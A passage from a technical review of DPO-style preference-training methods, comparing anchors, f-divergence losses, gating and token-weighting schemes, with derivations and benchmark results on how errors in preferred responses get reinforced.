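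In the Llama experiment, the preferred responses kept roughly their original likelihood under N-DPO. The model scored 24.97 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, versus 21.72 after DPO. Across seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, N-DPO raised the average by 3.04 points over the untrained model, while DPO lowered it by 3.25. Some of the gain comes from the length adjustment. In a separate comparison, removing only the penalty lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.7 to 1.9 points, depending on the model.

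In Mistral, N-DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 23.66 to 25.48, but token likelihoods fell further. The average change per token went from −0.30 to −0.48, and the average among outliers went from −4.09 to −6.02. Im and colleagues used a learning rate three times as high for N-DPO, which may explain the larger falls. The token figures also combine preferred and rejected responses, so some of the extra fall may be in text that training was meant to suppress. Either way, a model's answers can improve while the tokens in its training responses become less likely.

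No published study appears to have measured separately how the probabilities of flawed and sound tokens change. Im and colleagues sorted tokens by type, and Yuan and colleagues compared the words that distinguished two responses with the words they shared, but neither group sorted them by correctness. Using the sentence labels that Gu and colleagues produced for Mask-DPO, a researcher could run ordinary DPO and record how the probabilities of false and true sentences in the preferred responses change. The comparison would need tokens that started at similar probabilities, because a token's probability affects how strongly training pushes it.

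### Whether to discard similar pairs

Filtering out similar pairs removes a cause of displacement, but it can also remove useful comparisons. Two answers that differ only in whether the year is 1913 or 1927 isolate the error better than two unrelated answers do, although training on lightly edited pairs can fail in other ways. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should keep difficult pairs and train on them differently.

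The MixDPO paper calls a pair difficult if its two responses have similar quality ratings. Training models with DPO on groups of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs gave worse results for the more difficult groups. MixDPO therefore applies DPO to the easier pairs first and then SFT to the preferred responses of the difficult ones. In the main experiment, 7,387 pairs with a rating gap below 0.5 went to SFT. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3-8B.

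| Training on UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPO on 50% of pairs, selected by CHES | 6.16% | 11.93% |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, selected by CHES | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% |

Filtering by CHES lowered both scores, and removing half the data lowered them more than removing a tenth. This is consistent with the refusal experiment, in which most pairs gave the model no information about whether to refuse. Razin and colleagues themselves suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following and may need no remedy there. Scoring the pairs is also slow. In Pang and colleagues' tests, computing CHES took 50 minutes, while training took 40.

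The case for MixDPO is weaker than it looks from the table. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark scored by a judge model, the same LLaMA model won 16.6% of comparisons after MixDPO and 20.4% after DPO. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 also depended on which pairs were used for SFT. Raising the rating threshold from 0.5 to 1 reduced the length-controlled score to 6.48%, below ordinary DPO's score. In another test, Pang and colleagues swapped the most difficult tenth of the pairs with the next most difficult tenth, and the score dropped to 8.72%.

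CHES would not necessarily remove the pairs with similar ratings. Two responses can be equally good and have little in common, or differ by one word that makes one of them wrong. Pang and colleagues compared the ratings with a separate model's text embeddings and found that pairs with smaller rating gaps tended to have embeddings that were further apart. Using embedding distance to decide which pairs went to SFT gave a score of 8.75%, slightly below DPO's. MixDPO's advantage therefore does not show that SFT is the best use of pairs with similar text.

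*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) offers a different way to keep such pairs. The method makes small changes to the model's parameters and checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The results help to choose a direction for training without using the pair in a DPO-style loss.

When a preferred response contains errors, moving its pair to SFT trains the model to reproduce them along with the rest of the response, with no rejected response to offset them. AlpacaEval 2 is not designed to detect this problem. The limited evidence on accuracy is mixed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, LLaMA scored 55.49 after MixDPO and 53.46 after DPO, while Mistral scored 52.07 after MixDPO and 53.14 after DPO.

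## Adding a term that keeps the preferred response likely

MixDPO replaces the comparison with SFT for some pairs. A more common remedy for likelihood displacement keeps every comparison and adds an anchor term to the loss. This term rewards the model for giving the preferred response a high probability. It covers the whole response, so it can also reward the model for reproducing any errors in the response.

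### Two early anchors

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive in *Smaug* (2024). It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference model:

loss = −log σ(β × (margin − λ × max(0, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_w|x))))

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the start of training the penalty is zero, so the loss equals DPO's. If λ is 5 and the preferred response's log-probability falls by 2, the penalty subtracts 10 from the margin, and each training step weights the preferred tokens six times as heavily as the rejected ones. The penalty returns to zero once the response is back at its starting probability.

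Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used an anchor that never switches off:

loss = DPO loss − α × log π(y_w|x) / |y_w|

Here |y_w| is the number of tokens in the preferred response, so the added term is the SFT loss averaged over tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows it as a single setting in TRL, a library for training language models.

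Pang, Yuan and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 20 to 30 solutions to each problem, then paired solutions that had the right final answer with solutions that had a wrong one, treating the former as preferred. They set α to 1 on GSM8K, after trying values from 0.25 to 2. The table gives accuracy on three tests after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
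| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on preferred responses | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on preferred responses, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, the term added 11.3 points to DPO's score, and doing SFT before DPO did not match that gain. On MATH, a set of competition problems, SFT alone did almost as well as the anchored method. DPO made preferred responses less likely on GSM8K but slightly more likely on the other two tests, so preventing displacement cannot be the only reason the term helped.

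A response can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. This probably happens in some of the preferred responses for ARC-Challenge, whose science questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, so a model can guess right about a quarter of the time. Pang, Yuan and colleagues consider their method robust to this because accuracy still rose. But the term removed only about 12% of the errors that remained after DPO on ARC-Challenge, compared with 30% on GSM8K. This gap would be expected if the term helps less when preferred responses contain bad reasoning, although the two tests differ in many other ways.

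### What an anchor does to a wrong date

The first-order rule gives a prediction for flawed tokens. What follows is a derivation, not a measurement. If the anchor adds −λ × log π(y_w|x) to the loss, one training step changes the log-probability of a token t by

change in log π(t) ≈ η × c × g_t · (g_w − g_l) + η × λ × g_t · g_w

The second part comes from the anchor and does not involve the gradient of the rejected response. To first order, the anchor therefore always makes the preferred response as a whole more likely, although it can make individual tokens in it less likely.

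In the Canberra pair, the harmless word "founded" could receive a net push of −0.005. An anchor with λ at 0.05 adds 0.05 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.005, just enough to cancel this. The same anchor adds 0.05 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.04 to the logit of the wrong year, 1927, which doubles the push from its own term. It also lowers the logit of the correct year, 1913, by another 0.03. Like DPO, an anchor pushes hardest on the preferred tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability.

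The added term also reinforces errors that DPO alone would not affect. If both responses begin with "Founded in 1927" and the year is wrong, DPO raises the year's probability in the preferred response and lowers it equally in the rejected one, so the two effects cancel. The added term applies only to the preferred response, so it makes the wrong year more likely.

As training continues, the method moves towards SFT, because the comparison's coefficient c shrinks while λ stays the same. With α at 1, β at 0.1 and a preferred response of 200 tokens, λ is 1/200 = 0.005, a tenth of c's starting value. c falls to 0.005 when the margin reaches about 29, and after that the anchor is stronger. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives a similar result and counts it as an advantage, since the preferred response can keep gaining probability after the rejected one has almost vanished. If the preferred response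 contains an error, training keeps reinforcing the error too.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) compares the outcomes that minimize the SFT and DPO losses. The SFT loss reaches zero only when the preferred response has a probability of 1, but DPO's loss can reach zero with a probability of 0.2 on the preferred response, 0 on the rejected one and 0.8 on other responses. DPO therefore allows the model to favor a better answer than the preferred one, and keeping an SFT term throughout training gradually removes that possibility.

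DPO-Positive should do less harm, because its penalty is zero once the preferred response is at least as likely as it was at the start of training. But the penalty depends only on the probability of the whole response. If "1927" becomes more likely and "founded" becomes less likely by the same factor, the penalty stays at zero.

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with five anchor strengths from 0.01 to 0.5. The best result on AlpacaEval 2 came from 0.03, which raised the length-controlled score from DPO's 24.3% to 26.1% but left the raw win rate at 21.9%. Their term also appears to be an average per token, since at 0.5 it was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, which is only 0.69. If so, their best anchor was about a thirtieth as strong as the one Pang, Yuan and colleagues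 chose.

This fits the derivation, because UltraFeedback's preferred responses were chosen for overall quality without being checked against known answers. But the two studies also differed in model, task and the range of strengths they tried. A proper test would train a model with several anchor strengths on preferred responses of known quality, such as the five tiers in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, and count the errors in its output. If the derivation is right, the best anchor strength should fall as the preferred responses get worse.

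### SLIME and a floor under rejected tokens

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine an anchor with protection for the rejected response. They drop the reference model and add up three terms:

- anchor: −λ_w × (average log-probability of the preferred tokens)
- floor: λ_l × (average over the rejected tokens of softplus(−log π(t) − δ)^p)
- separation: λ_d × max(0, m_h − Δ) × σ(−κ × (Δ − m_s))

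Δ is the preferred response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's. The separation term pushes Δ up until it reaches m_h, which Afanasyev and Iov set to 1.5. The softplus function, log(1 + e^z), is a smooth version of max(0, z). With their settings, the floor's penalty grows steeply as a rejected token's probability drops below about 29%.

The floor protects the correct text in rejected responses, but it applies to true and false tokens alike. Under the published settings, when the two responses have the same average log-probability, the floor outweighs the separation term for any rejected token with a probability below about 1.6%. The net effect would be to raise that token's probability, even if it is part of a false claim. Once Δ passes 1.5, only the anchor and the floor remain, and they raise the probability of errors in both responses.

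Afanasyev and Iov tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, giving each SFT and then preference training on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores conversations from 1 to 10, SLIME beat DPO by 0.57 points with Llama 3.2, 0.63 with Qwen3 and 1.00 with Gemma 3. Qwen3 scored 5.93 with SLIME, about the same as its 5.95 before SFT. On Arena-Hard, SLIME scored higher than DPO with Qwen3 and Gemma 3 and lower with Llama 3.2, but all three differences were within the reported uncertainty.

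The anchor seems to matter most, since removing it from SLIME lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's 5.15. Removing the floor lowered the score to 5.74. Judged quality rose on one of the two benchmarks. Afanasyev and Iov do not report how the probability of preferred responses changed, and neither benchmark is designed to count factual errors.

### Remedies without an anchor term

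Another approach changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model. DPO's loss is derived from the goal of maximizing reward minus a penalty for moving away from that model. The penalty is a KL divergence, which belongs to a family called f-divergences. An f-divergence averages f(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from the reference model, and for KL, f(t) = t log t.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that f need not be convex, or bowl-shaped, for a DPO-style loss to work. It also shows that resisting displacement requires an f whose lowest point is at t = 1 or above, but does not prove that this is sufficient. KL's lowest point is at 0.37, so it allows solutions where both responses fall to 37% of their starting probability or less.

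Their loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its lowest point at 1. If ρ is a response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (log ρ_w / ρ_w − log ρ_l / ρ_l))

DPO has the same form without the two divisions. If the preferred response falls to half its starting probability, SquaredPO pushes it back up 3.4 times as strongly as DPO would with the same outer coefficient. log ρ / ρ peaks when the response reaches about 2.7 times its starting probability, so the loss stops rewarding increases beyond that point. A likelihood term drives the probability towards 1, whereas SquaredPO holds it near its starting value. This should limit how far training reinforces an error, although the error can still become more likely while the rest of the response becomes less likely.

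Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SquaredPO and with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred summaries still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. After one pass through the data, SquaredPO did no better than DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, scoring 29.2% against 29.6%. After four passes, SquaredPO's summaries beat the original model's in 51.0% of comparisons, while DPO's beat them in only 34.7%. SquaredPO prevented the damage from overtraining, but its summaries were about as good as the original model's. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

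*Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the push against a rejected response once that response is already unlikely. It multiplies the rejected term in the margin by a gate:

gate = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

In the main version, s is the geometric mean of the rejected tokens' probabilities. When s is 0.25, the gate is almost 1 and training proceeds as in DPO, but when s falls to 0.05, the gate drops to about 0.08 and the rejected response has little effect.

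With Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF, preferred responses gained 1.17 in log-probability instead of losing 11.90 as they did under DPO. Unrelated responses lost 1.42 instead of 27.55, and the margin grew by 8.48 instead of 14.45. Preferred responses became more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, though LLaMA-7B had almost no displacement to prevent. The evidence on quality is limited. Judge models compared responses to 30 prompts, from two of the four models, and chose the gated versions 52.0% to 68.7% of the time.

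Under the first-order rule, gating should have a side effect similar to an anchor's. With the gate at 0.08, the step is proportional to g_w − 0.08 × g_l, which is close to an SFT step on the preferred response. If the same error appears in both responses, g_w makes it more likely and the gated g_l term cancels little of that increase. The gate also slows the growth of the margin, so the preferred response keeps getting a strong push for longer.

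Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, likewise scale down only the rejected term, but do so when the margin reaches a target that grows with response length. They trained InternVL3, a model that takes images as well as text, and tested its accuracy on POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that are not in an image. The 14B version scored 88.48 before training, 86.89 after DPO and 89.22 after ACPO. Preferred responses also kept more of the probability they had gained early in training under ACPO than under DPO. Even under DPO they ended above their starting probability, so the improvement does not depend on displacement in the strict sense. The training pairs are proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

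### How clean the preferred responses need to be

A rough version of the derivation shows when an anchor turns a falling error into a rising one. Suppose a particular error occurs in a share f_w of preferred responses and a share f_l of rejected ones, and that its gradient is about the same everywhere. Ignoring the effects of other tokens, training makes it more likely if

f_w / f_l > c / (c + λ)

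Without an anchor, the right-hand side is 1, so an error becomes more likely only if it is more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. With c at 0.05 and λ at 0.005, the right-hand side is only slightly lower, at 0.91. Once c has fallen to 0.005, it is 0.5. An error in 30% of preferred and 50% of rejected responses, a ratio of 0.6, would therefore become less likely early in training and more likely later.

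A strong anchor is easiest to justify when someone has checked the preferred responses and DPO is making them less likely, as on GSM8K. If a judge chose the responses only for overall quality, a weak anchor or one that switches off is safer, and developers should measure factual accuracy as well as judged quality. Some training needs no anchor. *AIPO* (2024) reports that a variant of DPO improved a model even though preferred and rejected responses both became less likely. Its final method still adds a likelihood term to keep training stable.

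With sentence labels like those in Mask-DPO, a developer could also leave the false sentences out of the anchor. The anchor would then help keep "The capital is Canberra" likely without further raising the probability of "1927".

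## Weighting tokens when nobody has marked the errors

To leave false sentences out of an anchor or a loss, someone has to label them, and most preference data has only one label per pair. Several methods therefore try to infer from ordinary pairs how much each token should count. They replace DPO's margin with

weighted margin = (sum of w_t × d_t over preferred tokens) − (sum of w_t × d_t over rejected tokens)

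Here d_t is the change in a token's log-probability relative to the reference model, and w_t is the token's weight. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary margin. A sentence mask uses only the weights 0 and 1. A method that could find errors on its own would give low weights to false tokens in the preferred response and to true tokens in the rejected one.

### Protecting what the rejected response gets right

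GAW-PO changes the weights of rejected tokens only. By the first-order rule, pushing down a rejected token also pushes down the preferred response if their gradients point in similar directions. Dutulescu and colleagues measure this similarity and reduce the penalty on tokens where it is high. They compute the weights once, before training:

1. For each preferred response, they add up the gradients of its tokens. They first divide each gradient by 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so that a few surprising tokens don't dominate the sum.
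2. They average these sums over the whole dataset.
3. They take the inner product of each rejected token's gradient with the sum for the paired preferred response, and again with the dataset average. The larger of the two is the token's score, s_t.
4. They turn the score into a weight, w_t = σ(−s_t / m), where m is the largest absolute score in that rejected response.

The dataset average is meant to protect behaviour that preferred responses generally support, even when the paired response doesn't show it. The paired response gave the larger match for 79% of tokens.

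If three rejected tokens have scores of 4, 0 and −2, their weights are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.62. Dividing by m keeps the ratio between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO therefore never removes a penalty, and it penalises even the most harmful token less than DPO does.

In one annotated example, a chemistry question asks the model to classify oxides. The rejected response describes both osmium tetroxide and aluminium oxide as "Strongly basic (acidic)". The word in brackets is right for osmium tetroxide, which is acidic, but wrong for aluminium oxide, which reacts with both acids and bases. The token "acid" received a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong. A method that compared tokens without their context could not have distinguished the two uses.

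The method is designed to produce this behaviour, but Dutulescu and colleagues give only three such examples and did not measure how often high weights fall on errors across the dataset.

### How much the weights contribute

Dutulescu and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B, starting from its SFT checkpoint, on about 209,000 pairs. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, 0.97 points above DPO and 0.65 above TIS-DPO, an earlier weighting method that came second. GAW-PO beat DPO by 4.36 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 29.76, below both DPO's 33.26 and the 31.47 of the model before preference training.

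The comparison also favours GAW-PO because its learning rate was five times that of DPO and TIS-DPO. When Dutulescu and colleagues trained DPO at the same high rate, it behaved similarly to GAW-PO at the larger values of β. Much of the 0.97-point gain, measured at β = 0.1, may therefore come from the higher learning rate.

The results at low β are stronger evidence. A smaller β lets the policy move further, since a margin of 30 at β = 0.1 gives the same loss as a margin of 1,500 at β = 0.002. With equal learning rates, DPO did best near β = 0.02 and lost almost all its performance by β = 0.002. GAW-PO's average peaked at β = 0.002, and that peak, 47.82, was higher than DPO's best result at any β.

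Since every GAW-PO weight is below 1, part of this benefit could come from penalising rejected responses less overall. Dutulescu and colleagues tested this possibility with uniform and random weights at β = 0.002. They also tried a variant that sorts preferred responses into groups and compares each rejected token with the group averages instead of a single average for the whole dataset.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
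|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| GAW-PO with two groups | 46.60 | 63.01 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random, from 0 to 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

Giving every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, was enough to prevent the collapse. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, DPO lowered the preferred response's log-probability by 1 unit (4 − 5 = −1). Multiplying the rejected gradient by 0.489 raises that log-probability by 1.6 units (4 − 2.4 = +1.6). *DPO-Shift* relies on the same effect.

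Choosing the weights token by token added another 2.09 points, but more than half of that came from HumanEval+. On that benchmark, the variant with two groups scored about as low as uniform weights, even though it also computes its weights from gradients. GAW-PO also beat uniform weights by 2.83 points on BBH and by about 2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The controls therefore support selective weighting, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

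### Errors that a smaller penalty can reinforce

GAW-PO gives every preferred token a weight of 1, so training still raises the probability of the wrong year in the Canberra pair at full strength. Its smaller penalties on rejected tokens can make the problem worse, because DPO relies on rejected responses to offset errors in preferred ones.

If both responses open with "Founded in 1927", DPO's pushes on the wrong year cancel, but GAW-PO's do not. The rejected token's gradient is identical to one of the gradients in the preferred sum, so the token is likely to get a high score and a low weight. If the year's probability is 0.2 and its weight is the minimum of 0.27, the net push is 0.04 × (1 − 0.27) = +0.029, so GAW-PO would make the model more likely to produce the wrong year.

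Across a dataset, the outcome depends, as with anchors, on the shares of preferred and rejected responses that contain the error, f_w and f_l. Ignoring the effects of other tokens, training makes the error more likely if

f_w / f_l > w

where w is its typical weight in the rejected responses. With w at 0.489, an error in 30% of preferred and 50% of rejected responses becomes more likely, although DPO would make it less likely.

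The dataset average adds another risk, because GAW-PO uses it to protect whatever preferred responses have in common. If raters tend to favour flattery, the gradients of flattering phrases will tend to match that average, and GAW-PO would then reduce the penalty on flattery in rejected responses too. These are predictions from the weight formula. Dutulescu and colleagues did not count errors in what the model wrote, although some errors would lower its benchmark scores.

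### A weight based on ranks

In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) weight tokens partly because preferred responses can contain subtle errors. Their method assigns each position one weight, which applies to both the preferred and the rejected token there.

They begin with a theory of wrong labels. If η is the probability that a pair's label is reversed, the weight that minimises their bound on the resulting bias is proportional to

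exp(−λ × η × size of the gradient at that position)

where λ sets how strongly the method suppresses risky positions. The probability η belongs to the whole pair. Within a pair, the weights therefore differ only because some positions have larger gradients, whether or not the tokens there are wrong. A true fact that surprises the model can have as large a gradient as a false one.

Nobody knows η in practice, and computing a gradient for every position is expensive, so Zhu and colleagues use ranks instead. They pool all the tokens in a training batch and give each one a rank F, the share of those tokens to which the model assigns a lower probability. The weight at position t is

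w_t = γ × exp(−ρ × (F_l,t − F_w,t))

where F_w,t and F_l,t are the ranks of the preferred and rejected tokens, γ is 1.5 and ρ is 0.3. The caption of the paper's overview diagram leaves out the minus sign, which would reverse the effect. Only the version with the minus sign fits the stated aim, which is to suppress positions where the rejected token is unexpectedly likely compared with the preferred one.

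The Canberra pair suits this rule because its two responses match word for word except for the city and the year. Suppose 1927 ranks at 0.2 in the batch and 1788 at 0.7. The weight for the year is then 1.5 × exp(−0.15) = 1.29. If Canberra ranks at 0.5 and Sydney at 0.2, the weight for the city is 1.5 × exp(0.09) = 1.64. Relative to the city, the wrong year counts about a fifth less than it would under DPO. If both responses open with the same wrong year, the two ranks are equal and the pushes still cancel, which they don't under GAW-PO.

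However, the rule depends on the model's existing predictions. If the preferred response had given the correct year, 1913, and the model had assigned it 0.2, its weight would also have been 1.29. If the model is confident of a wrong year and the preferred response contains it, that year's weight goes up.

Matching tokens by position can also pair unrelated tokens. If the preferred response began "The capital city is Canberra", every later word would shift by one place, and the method would compare the city with a comma or the year with "in". Most real pairs differ much more than that, so the rejected token at a given position is nearly arbitrary, and the weight mainly reflects the probability the model assigns to the preferred token. When one response is longer, Zhu and colleagues pad the shorter one, so the last tokens of the longer response are matched only with padding.

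The weights also vary little, from 1.11 to 2.02 with the published settings, so PORT never gives a token less weight than DPO does. If every rank difference were zero, all weights would be 1.5, and PORT would be the same as DPO with β raised from 0.1 to 0.15.

### Flipped pairs and local errors

Zhu and colleagues tested PORT on AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback, after reversing the labels of 30% of the pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to those of the model before preference training. It leaves out ties and cases where the verdict changed with the order of the answers.

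| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| β-DPO, which adapts β during training | 63.2% | 50.2% |
| SamS, which selects pairs during training | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| PORT | 67.6% | 53.6% |

PORT clearly outperformed DPO with both models, but with Qwen3-4B it did no better than selecting whole pairs.

The experiments show that PORT performs well despite reversed labels. They provide much less evidence about errors inside preferred responses, because Zhu and colleagues inserted no local errors and did not compare the weights with error labels. Reversing a label marks the entire worse response as preferred, including its errors, style and omissions. A method can resist this by relying on the model's initial ranking of the two responses, without finding any particular mistake.

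One of their own analyses suggests that PORT works partly this way. They split 128 pairs into halves by how much higher, on average, the untrained model ranked the preferred response's tokens than the rejected one's. A reward model agreed with the dataset's labels on 82.8% of pairs in the half with the larger differences and on 59.4% in the other half. Rank differences therefore help somewhat in predicting which pairs have reliable labels. For tokens, the evidence is a correlation of 0.45 between the rank difference and the noise-weighted gradient size from the theory, across 8,752 tokens. The correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation in gradient size and doesn't show whether the tokens are wrong.

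Zhu and colleagues did not compare PORT with other token-level methods, or with a version that ignores ranks by setting ρ to 0. When they tuned the settings on held-out data, the uniform factor γ had a larger effect than ρ. With ρ at 0.3, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the average margin for the true labels from 0.09 to 0.31. With γ at 1.5, the margin stayed between 0.26 and 0.31 as ρ varied from 0.1 to 0.5.

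They also measured safety by training on HH-RLHF with 30% of labels reversed and having a classifier judge one response to each of 100 prompts. It rated 55% of PORT's responses as safe, compared with 42% of DPO's and 53% of SamS's. A weakness of this measure is that an irrelevant response can count as safe. When asked how to push a sister into a river, the PORT model replied with several sentences about Mother's Day and family visits, which the classifier rated as harmless.

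### Estimating rewards with two contrasting models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, had earlier tried to estimate how much each token contributes to a response's quality. They use two versions of a model, one biased towards preferred responses (π⁺) and the other towards rejected ones (π⁻). A token's estimated reward is log(π⁺/π⁻), which is positive if the first version finds the token more likely. The weight is

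- exp(reward) for preferred tokens
- exp(−reward) for rejected tokens

Liu and colleagues limit the reward to between −0.5 and 1.5, so a preferred token's weight lies between 0.61 and 4.48, and a rejected token's between 0.22 and 1.65. Unlike GAW-PO, this method can reduce the weight of an error in a preferred response, though never below 61% of its weight in DPO.

They built the contrasting models in three ways: with opposite instructions, with SFT on the preferred or the rejected responses, and with DPO on the original or the reversed labels. The DPO versions worked best. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons about safety, LLaMA2-7B gave safe answers 96.7% of the time when trained with token weights from the DPO versions, 89.6% with weights from the SFT versions, and 75.9% with weights from opposite instructions. Ordinary DPO reached 74.4%. The method needs about three times as much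 computation as DPO, but DPO with three times as many passes through the data reached only 79.8%.

Setting every weight to 1 gave 74.9%, so the estimated weights account for most of the improvement. Random weights gave only 21%, but this control is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe these weights as random numbers between the two limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If they drew the weights evenly from that range, about a quarter were negative, and training would have made the tokens with negative weights less likely in preferred responses and more likely in rejected ones.

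They also tested whether important words get high weights. GPT-4 picked out the words that made a response harmless, and on average those words had higher weights than 88.3% of the tokens in the response. This suggests that high weights fall on important words, but it doesn't show that low weights fall on errors, because nobody marked the errors or looked at where the lowest weights were. The words that make a refusal safe, such as "unethical", also recur in many responses, while a specific wrong date may occur only once.

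Such rare errors are a problem because Liu and colleagues train the contrasting models on the same pairs that they later weight. If 1927 appears in a preferred response, that pair pushes the year's probability up in π⁺ and down in π⁻. Both changes raise its estimated reward. In the Canberra pair, the wrong year also receives the largest push of any preferred token. Unless other pairs counteract this, the year could end up with one of the highest weights in the response.

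Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, partly avoid this. Their method, SePO, trains one small model with DPO on a random sample of the data and uses it to score the tokens in the full dataset, so many of the scored pairs are new to that model. SePO then keeps the highest-scoring tokens in preferred responses and the lowest-scoring ones in rejected responses, and drops the rest from the loss. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues keep 30% of the tokens. At that rate, a wrong date in a preferred response of 200 tokens has a direct effect only if it is among the 60 highest-scoring tokens, in which case it counts fully.

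In both methods, the score reflects which tokens are associated with winning responses. An error that is more common in preferred responses will therefore tend to score higher and get more influence. The weights in TIS-DPO also vary for reasons unrelated to content. Liu and colleagues found that in long responses, preferred and rejected alike, the weights tend to rise with a token's position. An error near the end of a long preferred response will therefore tend to get a higher weight than the same error near the beginning.

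The large safety gains may not extend to other tasks. In the OLMo comparison by Dutulescu and colleagues, TIS-DPO scored only 0.32 points above DPO. A small set of recurring words may determine the outcome of many safety comparisons, while wrong steps in calculations rarely recur in the same form.

### Credit that changes during training

All the weights so far except PORT's stay fixed once training begins. Zhao and colleagues argue that fixed weights go out of date, and their method, Se-DPO, recomputes them at every step. They call a token's weight its credit. A very small neural network computes it from two numbers:

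- the size of the token's implicit reward, |β × d_t|
- the entropy of the reference model's prediction at that position, which is high when the model is unsure what comes next

Zhao and colleagues then scale the credits to average 1 within each response. Under their theory, tokens should get more credit when their implicit rewards are large and less when the estimates are noisy, and they use entropy as a sign of noise. All credits stay at 1 for about the first 4% of training because the implicit rewards start at zero.

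In a separate run, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early on were still there at the end, compared with 20% expected by chance. Credit therefore shifts a lot between tokens, but this result doesn't show that it shifts towards the tokens that should get it.

The network receives the size of the implicit reward but not its sign, which could create a feedback loop for an error in a preferred response. Suppose the error is an unlikely wrong year. It gets a large push early in training, so its implicit reward grows quickly. If the network follows the theory, the year then receives more credit and an even larger push. High entropy might limit this effect if the model is unsure of the date. The same rule could help a correct preferred token that has lost much of its probability, because the extra credit would push it back up more strongly.

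The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are mixed. The table includes a version in which Zhao and colleagues computed the credits once, at the end of the initial phase, and then froze them.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Frozen credits | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Se-DPO did much better on the two benchmarks that count wins, and it kept most of its advantage on AlpacaEval 2 after adjustment for length. On MT-Bench it scored below the original model. In a second run, with labels from a different reward model, it scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.0 for DPO. Zhao and colleagues trace the low average in that run to mathematics, reasoning and coding, where the model scored between 3.9 and 4.6 out of 10, compared with above 9 in writing and the humanities.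 They give no such breakdown for DPO, so we can't tell how much Se-DPO changed each category, but the low scores are a reason to check factual and mathematical accuracy separately.

The frozen version is also a weak test of fixed weights, because the implicit rewards are still small and noisy after 4% of training. A stronger test would take credits from a finished run, freeze them and train again from the start.

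Zhao and colleagues found that the tokens receiving high credit in sample responses included variable names in code, character names in stories and line breaks in poems. These tokens may well be important, but the examples do not show how the network treats false statements.

### Telling a false claim from an unfamiliar one

None of these studies compares its weights with error labels for preferred responses. The signals they use also limit what the weights could find.

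Suppose a model gives 1913 and 1927 each a probability of 0.2 after "Canberra, founded in". Two preference pairs are identical except that the preferred response has the correct year, 1913, in one and the wrong year, 1927, in the other. GAW-PO gives both years a weight of 1. PORT also gives them equal weights, because they have the same rank and are paired with the same rejected token. Se-DPO starts with equal credits and applies equal updates, so the credits should stay similar at first. TIS-DPO and SePO can weight the two years differently if other pairs favour one, but DPO already learns from those pairs.

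The model's knowledge can still help when someone else wrote the preferred response. If the model is fairly accurate, many of the claims it assigns low probability will be false, and PORT will give lower weights to some of these false claims. Low probability should be a weaker sign of error when the model wrote both responses, as in Mask-DPO, because the model gave those errors enough probability to generate them.

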